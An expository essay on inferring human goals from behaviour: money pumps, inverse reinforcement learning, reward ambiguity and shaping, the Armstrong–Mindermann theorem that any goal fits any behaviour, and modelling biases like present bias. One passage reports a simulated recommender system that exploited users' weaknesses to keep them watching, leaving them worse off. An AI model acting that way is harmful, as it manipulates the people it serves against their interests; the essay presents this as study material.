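The stamp collector's money pump seems to show that people should have one ordering. Such schemes work best against someone whose preferences change predictably but who doesn't foresee the change. The smoker is an easy target, because he would pay up to 1.2 on Sunday to remove Tuesday's cigarette but values smoking it at 0.8 on Tuesday. A trader could charge him 1 on Sunday to take the cigarette away and 0.5 on Tuesday to give it back, leaving him 1.5 worse off with the same cigarette.

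The trader can't do this to the polite guest. She might pay him to put a second apple in the basket, but she would then get what she wanted, an apple she could take without being rude. So choices that break a consistency condition under one description of the options needn't lead to a loss.

Incomplete preferences are an intermediate case. Suppose the woman has accepted the good job abroad, and someone offers to release her so that she can care for her father. She can't rank the job against caring for him, so she may agree. If someone then offers her the lesser job, which she also can't rank against caring for him, she may agree again. She would then have swapped the good job for one that is worse by both her standards.

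But her preferences allow these swaps without requiring them. She can avoid the loss by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up. After turning down the good job, she would refuse the lesser one and stay with her father.

A drawback of this policy is that her choices now depend on her past. If she had never been offered the good job, she could have taken the lesser one. An observer who saw only her last decision might wrongly conclude that she preferred caring for her father to the lesser job.

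*Rational choice* proposes a test that allows for such cases. Any outcome that a person's choices permit her to reach through a series of decisions should be one she would have chosen directly from all the possible outcomes. The woman would never choose the lesser job when the good one is available, so she fails the test if her choices permit both swaps, but passes if she follows her policy. The paper argues that this test places some limits on what people may choose, but doesn't impose condition α, the requirement that the guest broke.

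Even a sound money-pump argument would show only that people have a reason to avoid certain patterns of choice. People may choose in those ways anyway, and they lose nothing if nobody offers them a series of trades that exploits the pattern. The smoker might be better off with one stable ranking, but that is no reason to think he has one.

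## How inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from behaviour

Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assume that a person is pursuing a single goal, which can be written as a scoring rule, and try to infer that rule from the person's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the rule and a machine learns by trial and error how to score well. The rule is easy to write for chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Few people could write one for clearing a table or driving considerately, so IRL researchers infer it by watching people do these things.

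### Situations, actions and rewards

The standard set-up has five parts:

- the situations a person can be in
- the actions available in each situation
- the probability that each action leads to each next situation
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for every step it lies in the future
- a reward function, which gives a number for each action in each situation

The first four parts make up the environment, which the observer usually knows or assumes. A policy specifies what the person does in each situation. The observer sees the policy, or a sample of the behaviour it produces, and tries to infer the reward function.

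The value of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the situation it leads to. Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker a reward of 5 on Tuesday and −7 the next morning, while abstaining gives him 0 on both days. If γ is 0.9, smoking is worth 5 − 0.9 × 7 = −1.3, so he should abstain. Suppose an observer then sees him smoke and assumes that he always does what is best by his own reward function. If she knows that the next morning's reward is −7, she must conclude that the cigarette gives him an immediate reward of at least 6.3.

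A reward function can guide a machine even in situations that nobody has demonstrated, which is an advantage over simply copying what people do. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest application they know of, in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh things like traffic, distance and scenery. The inferred rewards improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed a similar two-step approach for AI systems generally, which is to learn what to achieve from people's feedback and then train a machine to achieve it.

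### Why a reward of zero always fits

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) asked which reward functions would make an observed policy optimal. A reward function fits if it makes the person's action in every situation worth at least as much as any alternative. Each comparison rules out some reward functions, but many usually remain.

A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. If nothing matters to a person, all actions are equally good, so whatever they do is optimal. This fits the smoker whether or not he smokes, and the avenger whether or not she pays. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that watching the person in more environments cannot rule it out.

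Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out a reward of zero for everything, which would fit any behaviour, but it can overstate how much a person values something. Suppose Ann can keep $10 or pay $2 to punish a cheat, and she punishes every time. If each dollar is worth 1 to her, her choices show only that punishing is worth at least 2. The method would give punishing the highest value the researcher allows, because that makes the margin widest.

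### Boltzmann rationality

Now suppose that Ann punishes 80 percent of the time. A researcher who assumed she always did what was best would have to conclude that she was indifferent, so that punishing was worth exactly 2. Many researchers instead assume Boltzmann rationality, which means that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

probability of an action = exp(β × its value) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

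The parameter β measures how reliably a person chooses the better action. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best action.

Keeping the money is worth 10 to Ann. Punishing is worth 8 + v, where v stands for whatever she gets out of it. The formula implies that

0.8 / 0.2 = exp(β × (8 + v − 10))

and taking logarithms gives β × (v − 2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. If β is 1, v is 3.39. If β is 0.5, v is 4.77, because someone who chooses less reliably needs a stronger reason to punish 80 percent of the time. Ann's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the strength of her apparent taste for punishment depends on a number that the researcher assumed.

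The calculation is also based on the assumption that her sacrifice reflects a preference. Because v combines all the motives an avenger might have, it can't show whether she knowingly gave up happiness.

Watching Ann at a second price would help to separate v from β:

| Assumption | Punishes when it costs $2 | Punishes when it costs $4 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1, v = 3.39 | 80% | 35% |
| β = 0.5, v = 4.77 | 80% | 60% |

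If she punishes 35 percent of the time at $4, the first row is right, as long as v, β and the value of a dollar are the same at both prices.

Noise in Ann's choices can even help us infer her goal. If nothing mattered to her, she would punish half the time, so a reward of zero no longer fits if she punishes more often than that. How often she punishes also indicates how much better she finds punishing, whereas if she chose with perfect reliability, we would learn only which option she finds better.

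But noise can also hide inconsistency, because a researcher can fit a reward function to contradictory choices by lowering β and treating the contradictions as errors. Fitting a reward function to someone's choices with IRL is therefore no evidence that they have a single preference ordering.

### What remains ambiguous when the model is right

Even if Ann is Boltzmann-rational and a researcher has watched her long enough to know exactly how likely she is to choose each option in every situation, many reward functions will still fit her behaviour.

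Some of the reward functions that fit the same behaviour differ only in their zero point and unit, as do utility functions that represent the same preferences over lotteries. No experiment can distinguish these reward functions if β is unknown. Amin and Singh argue that there is no need to distinguish them, because they represent the same incentives.

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if a person is Boltzmann-rational, assuming the wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. Ann's overall gain from punishing, for example, doubles from 1.39 to 2.77 when the assumed β falls from 1 to 0.5. But v doesn't double, because the researcher had already fixed the value of a dollar at 1.

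Another ambiguity, called reward shaping, can completely change the apparent motive. Suppose Ann has to travel to an office to punish the cheat, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| What Ann does | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0 | 0 |
| Travels to the office | −2 | 7 |
| Punishes the cheat when she gets there | 5 | −5 |
| Leaves the office without punishing him | 0 | −10 |

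Under reward A, Ann dislikes the journey and likes punishing. Under reward B, she likes the journey and dislikes punishing, but would hate to leave without punishing. Both rewards predict the same behaviour because they assign the same value to travelling and then punishing (−2 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5 under A and 7 − 0.9 × 5 = 2.5 under B), and because, once she is at the office, punishing is worth 5 more than leaving under both.

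Reward B adds a bonus of 9 when Ann arrives at the office and takes away 10 when she leaves. The two cancel out, because a loss of 10 one step later is worth 9 now. In general, a researcher can choose any number Φ for each situation and add

γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

to the reward for each step, without changing how anyone with that discount factor would behave. Here Φ is 10 at the office and 0 everywhere else.

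The researcher also can't tell how an action's reward divides among its possible results. Suppose Ann can report a cheat to the office, which fines half the people she reports and warns the other half. If a fine is worth 10 to her and a warning 0, reporting has an expected reward of 5. It would also be 5 if those values were swapped, so her reports don't reveal which outcome she wants.

Skalse and Abate proved that when the researcher knows β, γ and the environment, only these last two ambiguities remain, and all the reward functions that fit rank every possible policy in the same order. A machine acting for Ann in that environment would therefore do equally well with any of them, even if it were completely wrong about her motives.

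### Watching people in more environments

Researchers usually see people in only some of the situations that matter. Amin and Singh imagine an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square, x. It may care only about x, or it may also like another square, y, on the way. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that it likes y too. In another, it goes to y instead of x when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which shows something about how much it likes each.

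Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter can recover an optimal agent's rewards as precisely as she likes, apart from their units, if she can arrange any consequences for its actions and the rewards are not all equal. She first uses pairs of choices to find the best and worst situations, then compares each remaining situation with gambles between those two, as in the promise-keeper's lottery. The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations.

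Real experimenters have much less control, and a single environment can be very misleading. In simulations by Amin and Singh, one square in a 10-by-10 grid maze had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. Even for the best of many methods that used only one maze, the largest error in any square's reward averaged more than 5.

Combining data from different environments also requires the reward function to stay the same in all of them. That may be reasonable for a mouse looking for food, but people in John List's experiment became much less generous when they could take money as well as give it. Anyone explaining both versions with one reward function over final payoffs would have to treat this systematic change as noise.

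### Using a learned reward somewhere new

Rewards that fit Ann's behaviour equally well where the researcher watched her can lead to very different choices elsewhere. Suppose a machine uses her inferred rewards with a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.9. Under reward A, travelling to punish the cheat is worth −2 + 0.3 × 5 = −0.5, so the machine keeps her at home. Under reward B, it is worth 7 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, so the machine sends her out.

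A change in consequences can have the same effect. If the office starts fining 90 percent of the people Ann reports, reporting is worth 9 to her if she wants fines but only 1 if she wants warnings. If the trouble of making a report subtracts 4 from that value, she should keep reporting if she wants fines and stop if she wants warnings.

Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny change in the consequences of actions can make reward functions that fitted the observed behaviour equally well disagree as much as possible. Suppose one reward function assigns 1,005 to a fine and −995 to a warning, and another assigns the reverse. If the office fines half of the reported cheats and warns the rest, reporting has an expected reward of 5 under both functions. If it fines 51 percent, the expected reward is 25 under the first and −15 under the second.

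This is a worst case, and a researcher could reasonably doubt that a fine matters so much to Ann. Skalse and Abate note that excluding some reward functions in advance can avoid some of these problems, as long as the true one isn't among those excluded. But the researcher needs grounds for excluding them other than the behaviour to be explained.

When consequences change, the effect of reward shaping depends on how the researcher records the rewards. Suppose roadworks mean Ann reaches the office only one time in four. If her bonus of 9 is for arriving, she receives it only when she arrives, and rewards A and B still lead to the same choice, which is to stay at home. If the researcher has recorded a reward of 7 just for setting out, she would set out anyway under reward B. Rawat and Rust warn that rewards recorded the second way can predict the wrong behaviour in a new environment.

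The same disagreements make a second environment informative. If Ann stops reporting cheats when fines become more common, she probably wanted warnings. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that if someone chooses with a similar kind of noise, observing that person with two different discount factors, or in two environments that differ enough, can determine the reward function up to a constant.

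Researchers have also tried to remove the shaping from a learned reward. Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged robot that used such a reward to learn a new way to crawl after researchers disabled two of its legs. A robot trained to imitate behaviour failed completely. However, the proof that this method recovers the true reward assumes that actions have predictable results and that rewards depend only on the situation, not on the action. The second assumption excludes people who value the act of giving or keeping their own word.

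### The economists' version

Economists began working on nearly the same problem in the 1980s, more than a decade before Ng and Russell. They use dynamic discrete choice models to infer preferences from a series of decisions, usually to predict how people would respond to a new policy. Economists used one of these models to estimate what would happen if Denmark cut its tax on new cars and raised its tax on petrol.

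Rawat and Rust show that the standard economic model leads to the same kind of formula as IRL, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. But economists and IRL researchers explain the noise differently. Under Boltzmann rationality, Ann makes a mistake when she keeps her money. In the economists' model, she always chooses what is best for her, but sometimes has reasons the observer can't see, such as being short of cash that day. Both models give v = 3.39 when β is 1, but a machine acting for Ann should correct her choices to keep the money if they are mistakes and respect them if she has hidden reasons.

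Economists also face the ambiguity between rewards A and B. With 10 situations and 2 actions in each, a policy has only 10 independent probabilities, while a reward function has 20 numbers. Economists often deal with this by assuming they know the reward for one action in each situation. If they set the reward for leaving the office without punishing the cheat at 0, they get reward A. But if Ann hates letting a cheat go, reward A is wrong, even though it fits her behaviour perfectly.

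Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous", and give an example in which a perfect fit tells us little. If β is 1, setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability reproduces any behaviour in which every action has a nonzero probability. For Ann, that gives rewards of −0.22 for punishing and −1.61 for keeping the money. These rewards only restate her behaviour, like the function that gave a score of 1 to whatever the dinner guest did.

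Better-founded assumptions can lead to successful predictions. Rawat and Rust cite a model by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin that accurately predicted how the treatment group in a field experiment would change its behaviour, using data from the control group.

Both fields also have to separate preferences from beliefs. Suppose β is 1 and Ann cares only about whether the cheat actually loses money. If she is sure that her punishment will work, his loss is worth 3.39 to her. If she thinks it has an even chance of working, his loss must be worth twice as much, or 6.77, to explain the same behaviour. If she later learns that punishments always work, she will still punish 80 percent of the time in the first case, but 99 percent in the second.

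Researchers usually assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Some IRL methods learn directly from records of what happened after each action instead of modelling the consequences, but Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still make this assumption implicitly. Researchers can also assume the reward and infer the beliefs. In a study of professional tennis, Axel Anderson and colleagues assumed that servers wanted only to win the game, and concluded that the servers had mistaken beliefs about where to serve.

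Assuming that people's beliefs are accurate is especially risky when interpreting revenge. An observer who assumed that the students in Kevin Carlsmith's experiment had predicted their moods correctly would mistake their forecasting error for a knowing sacrifice of well-being.

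## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

A researcher who assumes that Ann is Boltzmann-rational infers that she wants whatever she usually does. Someone who thought that anger makes her punish against her own interests would reject that assumption. Even a complete record of her behaviour would not settle the disagreement.

### Three readings of Ann

Ann punishes a cheat 80 percent of the time when it costs her $2 of the $10 she could keep. She may simply want revenge. If β is 1, revenge is worth 3.39 to her, so punishing is worth 11.39, including the remaining $8, and keeping all the money is worth 10.

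Alternatively, revenge may be worth nothing to her, while anger adds an impulse of 3.39 towards punishing. She then loses 2 whenever she punishes, but she does it just as often, because the impulse raises the weight on punishing from 8 to 11.39, against 10 for not punishing.

Her values may also all be the reverse of what they seem. Suppose each dollar is worth −1 to her and the act of punishing is worth −3.39, but β is −1, so she usually picks the worse option. Keeping the money is then worth −10 in total and punishing −11.39, and she again punishes 80 percent of the time.

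| Reading | Value of keeping the money | Value of punishing | What an assistant would do for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants revenge | 10 | 11.39 | Punish the cheat every time |
| Anger distorts her choice | 10 | 8 | Stop her from punishing |
| Her values are reversed | −10 | −11.39 | Stop her from punishing, and give her money away if it can |

The reversed values fit Ann's behaviour as well as the other two readings do. Hardly anyone would take them seriously, so people must have some reason other than her behaviour for dismissing them.

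Changing the price doesn't help distinguish the three readings, because all of them predict that she will punish 35 percent of the time if it costs $4. Reward shaping changed Ann's apparent motives but left an assistant with the same best policy in the same environment. This ambiguity is more serious, because an assistant would act differently depending on the reading, even in the situation where the researcher watched her.

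Waiting until Ann calms down would not settle whether anger made her punish by mistake. Suppose that a day later she punishes only 12 percent of the time, as the formula predicts for someone who gets nothing from revenge. She might still want revenge when she is angry and not when she is calm, just as people want food when they are hungry and not after dinner.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is completely general. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, the process that turns a reward function into a policy, including any errors. The pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π.

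In this setup, the observer has the advantage of already knowing the person's whole policy, so he has nothing more to learn by watching. He only has to work out which part of the policy comes from the planner and which from the reward.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward into π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Ann might want revenge, world peace or anything else, and a planner that always produces her actual behaviour, whatever she wants, will fit in each case.

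The theorem would matter less if an assistant could find a policy that did reasonably well under every possible goal. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to rule this out. A policy's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best possible policy. For any policy the assistant chooses, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

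Suppose that under a reward function R the best policy earns 10, the worst earns −6 and the assistant's earns 4, so its regret is 6. Under the negative, −R, the signs change, so the best policy earns 6 and the assistant's earns −4, a regret of 10. The two regrets always add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, here 16, so at least one must be half the gap or more.

This is a worst case, and it doesn't show that −R is likely. An observer could reasonably ignore −R if he had grounds for thinking it absurd, but those grounds must come from something other than the policy, because both R and −R fit it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without an additional premise.

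### Do simpler explanations win?

Scientists face a similar problem when they draw a curve through data points, because infinitely many curves fit. They usually choose a simple one, following the principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether the same preference for simplicity would exclude absurd pairs of planner and reward. They measured how complex a pair is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

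Three "degenerate" pairs fit any policy:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Produces her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she most dislikes |

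An assistant would have no reason to do anything for her under the first pair, would help her repeat all her mistakes under the second, and would try to thwart her under the third. The second reward function uses the same trick as the one that gave a score of 1 to whatever the dinner guest did.

The argument that these pairs are simple has three steps:

1. A program for any pair that fits needs only a short addition to produce the policy, which is to apply the planner to the reward.
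2. A program for the policy needs only a short addition to produce each degenerate pair. For example, "score 1 if the action matches the policy, otherwise 0" gives the second reward function.
3. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the degenerate ones.

Suppose the simplest pair that fits takes a program of 1,000,000 bits, and the two additions take 500 bits together. Each degenerate pair then takes at most 1,000,500 bits.

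Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that simplicity barely distinguishes the right pair of planner and reward function from its reverse. If a pair fits Ann's policy, so does the pair made of the negated reward function and a planner that flips the sign of every reward before planning. The program for the reversed pair needs only two more minus signs.

Both proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which the additions are short. This rules out an invented language in which a single symbol stands for the right pair and every other pair takes a million symbols. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but the assumption seems mild, since picking the highest number from a list takes a few lines in any ordinary language. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't remove the problem. The pair in which Ann wants nothing runs about as fast as the policy itself,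 and so do the other two if the planner can read the reward function's code.

The proofs show that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but the right pair might be just as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann, who define the right pair as one that matches human judgements about what is rational, conjecture that it is more complex. They argue that such a pair has to specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on whose judgement it matches, because people disagree about what is rational. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour without finding one.

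These arguments don't rule out that the simplest program for Ann's policy might work by representing her goals and biases and combining them. The right pair would then be about as simple as the policy, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer than the policy because they contain it. The main objection is that the right pair contains information that the policy leaves open, such as how far anger distorts each choice. The complexity of human psychology is a weaker objection, because it makes the policy complex too. The extra information makes the right pair longer unless a short program can work it out from the policy. Nobody has found such a program, which is some evidence, but not proof, that none exists.

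Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed pair is still almost as simple as the pair it reverses. Its two minus signs could matter to an observer who halves a pair's probability for every extra bit, since he would consider a pair that is ten bits longer about a thousand times less likely. But this penalty would depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language. In a language where "pick the lowest" is a shorter command than "pick the highest", he might consider the reversed pair more likely.

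### A perfectly consistent avenger

The problem would remain even if Ann's choices were perfectly consistent. Suppose she always punishes when it costs less than $3.39 and never when it costs more. A utility function that counts the money she keeps, plus 3.39 for each punishment, predicts all her choices. She may want revenge that much, or she may care only about money but get angry enough to punish whenever it costs less than $3.39. Her choices pass GARP either way, so passing it doesn't show that the utility function that fits them measures what she wants.

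Consistency can even make goals harder to infer. Freer and Nosratabadi (2024), in *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models*, studied theories in which people first narrow a menu to a shortlist, then choose the best option on it. Someone who always picks coffee over tea may prefer coffee, or may never have considered tea. In many of these theories, perfectly consistent choices reveal nothing about preferences.

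Inconsistent choices can reveal more. Suppose she picks coffee when offered coffee and tea, but picks tea when the menu also includes juice. One of these theories assumes that removing an option she hadn't noticed never changes her choice. Removing the juice changes her choice from tea to coffee, so under this theory she must have noticed the juice and must prefer tea to it.

Freer and Nosratabadi applied four such theories to experimental choices among ten options, which form 45 pairs. Assuming people considered everything on the menu, their choices revealed which option they preferred in 63 percent of the pairs on average. Under the most informative of the four theories, the figure was 2 percent. Adding the assumption that people always consider at least two options raised it to about 20 percent. More choices would not necessarily solve the problem. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational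 Choice* (2026) notes that several theories of this kind allow more than one explanation of a person's choices even when an observer has seen a choice from every possible menu.

### People read each other's goals

People routinely infer goals from behaviour, which is puzzling if such inference is impossible. Someone who sees a woman reach for a cup and miss concludes that she wanted the cup. Rawat and Rust describe psychological models in which observers do something close to IRL, working backwards from actions to the goals, costs and possibly false beliefs that would explain them. People also allow for each other's mistakes fairly easily.

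Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a goal or a mistake that they could not have learned from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Most people would think this too obvious to mention, but a machine without such assumptions would have no basis for inferring it.

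The main question is how many assumptions a machine would need to separate goals from mistakes. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* presents a version of the theorem for a general audience. One reader replied that a few obvious constraints would be enough. He had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. Reversed values imply that he wanted to stab himself, so this one example seems to rule them out.

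The example eliminates these explanations only for an observer who already believes that people don't want to stab themselves. Armstrong answers that any particular bad explanation is easy to exclude, but a vast number remain, and excluding enough of them amounts to writing out the right answer by hand. The reader thought that a modest set of examples could remove most of the harmful explanations, which might be good enough. Neither side demonstrated its claim. The theorem shows that at least one assumption is needed, but a few might be enough.

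Behaviour can also reveal mistakes if the observer restricts which goals are possible. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver with limited attention who has to avoid cones and parked cars. The researchers tried to explain the driver's behaviour as that of someone who noticed everything but liked or disliked patches of ice to an unknown degree. In one layout, no degree of liking or disliking ice could explain what the driver did. If they had allowed a separate reward for every action in every situation, some reward function would have fit. Likewise, an observer who assumed that Ann valued only money would have to treat her punishing as a mistake.

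Shared assumptions can be useful without being universal, but they vary between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People would probably disagree even more about whether revenge is a goal or a mistake.

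### Words, regrets and brains

Asking Ann whether she wants revenge would not settle the question, because her answer is also behaviour. A complete policy already includes everything she would say, so the theorem still applies. If she says she regrets punishing, an observer can conclude that it was a mistake only by assuming that she is sincere and knows her own mind. She might say so because she is embarrassed by a wish she really has. The men who punished cheats in secret also give reason for caution about self-reports, because their stated desire for retribution hardly predicted how much they paid.

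A person's internal reasoning provides information that isn't in their policy. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, can beat it only if he holds two particular cards, but he is betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Both goals explain the call, even though they are opposites.

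If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether she calls when the cards favour her or when Bob's behaviour suggests that he will win. But the observer would have to be sure that a variable named "probability of winning" represented that probability. Nothing in a human brain is labelled, so the observer would first have to work out what each pattern of activity means.

Addiction is a practical case. Zhu (2026) argues in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* that rational addicts and addicts whose cravings override their plans could behave the same way and express the same wish to stop. Theories of these two kinds of addiction predict different patterns of dopamine activity, so brain measurements could in principle distinguish them, though Zhu thinks current studies can't.

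Zhu argues that no data, even from successful measurements, can determine the standard for judging whether someone is better off. For example, a scan might show that craving raised the value the smoker's brain gave to a cigarette, but not whether that value was distorted.

Armstrong's post makes the same point with a machine whose whole program is known. The machine presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and from then on it presses a different button. The switch may have overridden the machine's goal, freed it to pursue the goal it had all along, or changed its goal. The same three descriptions could fit an insult that makes Ann vengeful.

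### Starting from near-rational planners

Perhaps an observer should assume that people are roughly rational unless evidence suggests otherwise. People who systematically did the opposite of what they wanted would not survive long, and the close agreement between choices and predicted happiness in the surveys by Benjamin and colleagues suggests that most people pursue at least one of their goals competently. An observer could make this assumption precise by favouring planners that would do well with many reward functions. This would exclude planners that ignore their goals or always pick the worst option.

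But favouring rational planners would not exclude the pair in which Ann wants to do exactly what she does, because the planner in that pair is perfectly rational. It gives a good reason to reject reversed values, but it also favours the explanation that Ann wants revenge over the explanation that anger distorted her choice. Taken to its limit, it would mean interpreting every mistake as something the person wanted.

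A near-rational planner works best when mistakes are less common than good choices. According to earlier work by Skalse and Abate, summarised in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can be confident of finding the best policy only if the person takes the best action most often. Suppose revenge is worth nothing to Ann and anger adds an impulse of 1. Punishing then has a pull of 9, against 10 for keeping the money, so she punishes 27 percent of the time. The observer correctly concludes that keeping the money is better for her, but estimates the difference as 1 instead of 2. With an impulse of 3.39 she punishes 80 percent of the time, and he wrongly concludes that punishing is better for her.

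Even a small error in the model of behaviour can also matter. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof by Joey Hong and co-authors that when actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small error in that model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate report more encouraging experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which the error in the reward shrank as the model of behaviour improved. Assuming that people are nearly rational is therefore a defensible starting point for everyday choices, where people mostly do what they would endorse, but the assumption is weakest for revenge and addiction, where the typical choice may itself be the mistake.

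### Assumptions for revenge, urges and duty

We need different normative assumptions to interpret sacrifices of well-being, depending on what people might be getting wrong. For each kind of choice, the table gives one assumption and an alternative that a reasonable person could hold.

| Choice | A normative assumption | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ann pays to punish a cheat | What she would pay when calm is what revenge is worth to her. | Anger shows her how much the wrong really matters. |
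| The smoker lights a cigarette | The plan he made while calm outranks a choice he makes during a craving. | Only someone with a craving knows what a cigarette is worth. |
| The promise-keeper helps her friend | A sacrifice she still endorses after reflection is one of her goals. | Her upbringing makes her neglect her own happiness. |

With this assumption, we can answer a question about Ann that was otherwise unanswerable, by measuring how often she still punishes a day later. If she punishes 80 percent of the time, revenge is worth 3.39 to her and anger distorted nothing. If she punishes 12 percent of the time, revenge is worth nothing to her and anger added all 3.39. If she punishes half the time, revenge is worth 2 to her and anger added the other 1.39.

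For the smoker, the choice of assumption determines whether an assistant hides his cigarettes or fetches them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a similar conflict, using systems that recommended videos to 150 imaginary users. Some features of the videos matched what users valued, while others, such as cliffhangers, only exploited their weaknesses. One system knew everything about the users and tried to keep them watching. They finished 77 percent of its videos but ended up worse off than if they had done something else. Another system chose the videos they would value most, and it left them better off, although they finished only 46 percent. Gorman and Armstrong could measure the harm because they had decided in advance that users' attraction to cliffhangers was a weakness rather than a preference.

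Trusting calm judgement can also go wrong. Emily thought, on reflection, that she should finish a doctorate that didn't suit her. An assistant that trusted that view, as it would a smoker's calm judgement, would have talked her out of leaving the programme.

An assistant might try to correct the promise-keeper's choice even though it isn't a mistake. If it assumes that only happiness can be a goal, it will treat keeping her promise as a bias and try to get her to the seaside. If it assumes that whatever she endorses is a goal, it will help her carry boxes, but it will also defer to someone who endorses a duty only because a strict upbringing taught them to feel guilty. Asking whether a person would still endorse the duty without the guilt might distinguish the two cases, but that test relies on the assumption that guilt distorts judgement instead of informing it.

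## Learning from people whose mistakes are modelled

An observer who has decided what counts as a mistake can build it into his model of how people choose, then look for goals that would produce the observed behaviour in someone who makes that mistake. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this for false beliefs and present bias in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their example is a person who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes he could quit. A model that treats errors as random noise might predict his behaviour well and still get his values wrong.

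### A walk past a doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues imagine Alice, who is looking for somewhere to eat. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop, and she stops there instead. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to a closer branch of the shop. Her walk is therefore a poor way of getting either meal.

Present bias can explain it. In their model, the value of a reward d steps away is multiplied by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures the strength of the bias. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a meal can be tempting and then disappointing. Suppose k is 1, doughnuts are worth 10 on arrival and −10 a step later, and the café is worth 5 at both steps.

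| Where Alice is | Doughnuts | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 3 steps from the doughnuts and 5 from the café | 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.5 | 5/6 + 5/7 = 1.5 |
| At the doughnut shop, 2 steps from the café | 10/1 − 10/2 = 5 | 5/3 + 5/4 = 2.9 |

Alice sets out for the café but changes her mind at the shop. She is "naive", meaning she doesn't foresee this. Beth has similar tastes but is "sophisticated", so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

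To infer what kind of person took a walk, the program considers many possible people who differ in tastes, beliefs, present bias and randomness. It calculates how likely each would be to take that walk, then multiplies this by how probable such a person was to begin with. The output is a probability for every combination of these traits, so several explanations of the walk can remain plausible.

The program infers that Alice either chooses very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than doughnuts, but not so much more that she would have resisted them. With the numbers above, the café's reward must be between about 1.6 and 8.6 if it is the same both times.

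Another possible explanation for Beth's detour is that she wanted noodles and did not know that the noodle shop on that route was closed. A system that ignored false beliefs would miss this possibility.

### Comparing the program with people

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In one experiment, 120 participants had seen two earlier trips suggesting that the walker preferred the café, and they knew she had accurate information. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.

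Another 71 participants had no such background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and different tastes more often than temptation. The program's three most plausible explanations for each route matched theirs.

In the last experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once, taking Beth's detour on the trip to the café. The program put the probability that this person preferred the café at 59 percent, and 54 percent of participants thought so too. A version of the program without present bias inferred a preference for doughnuts.

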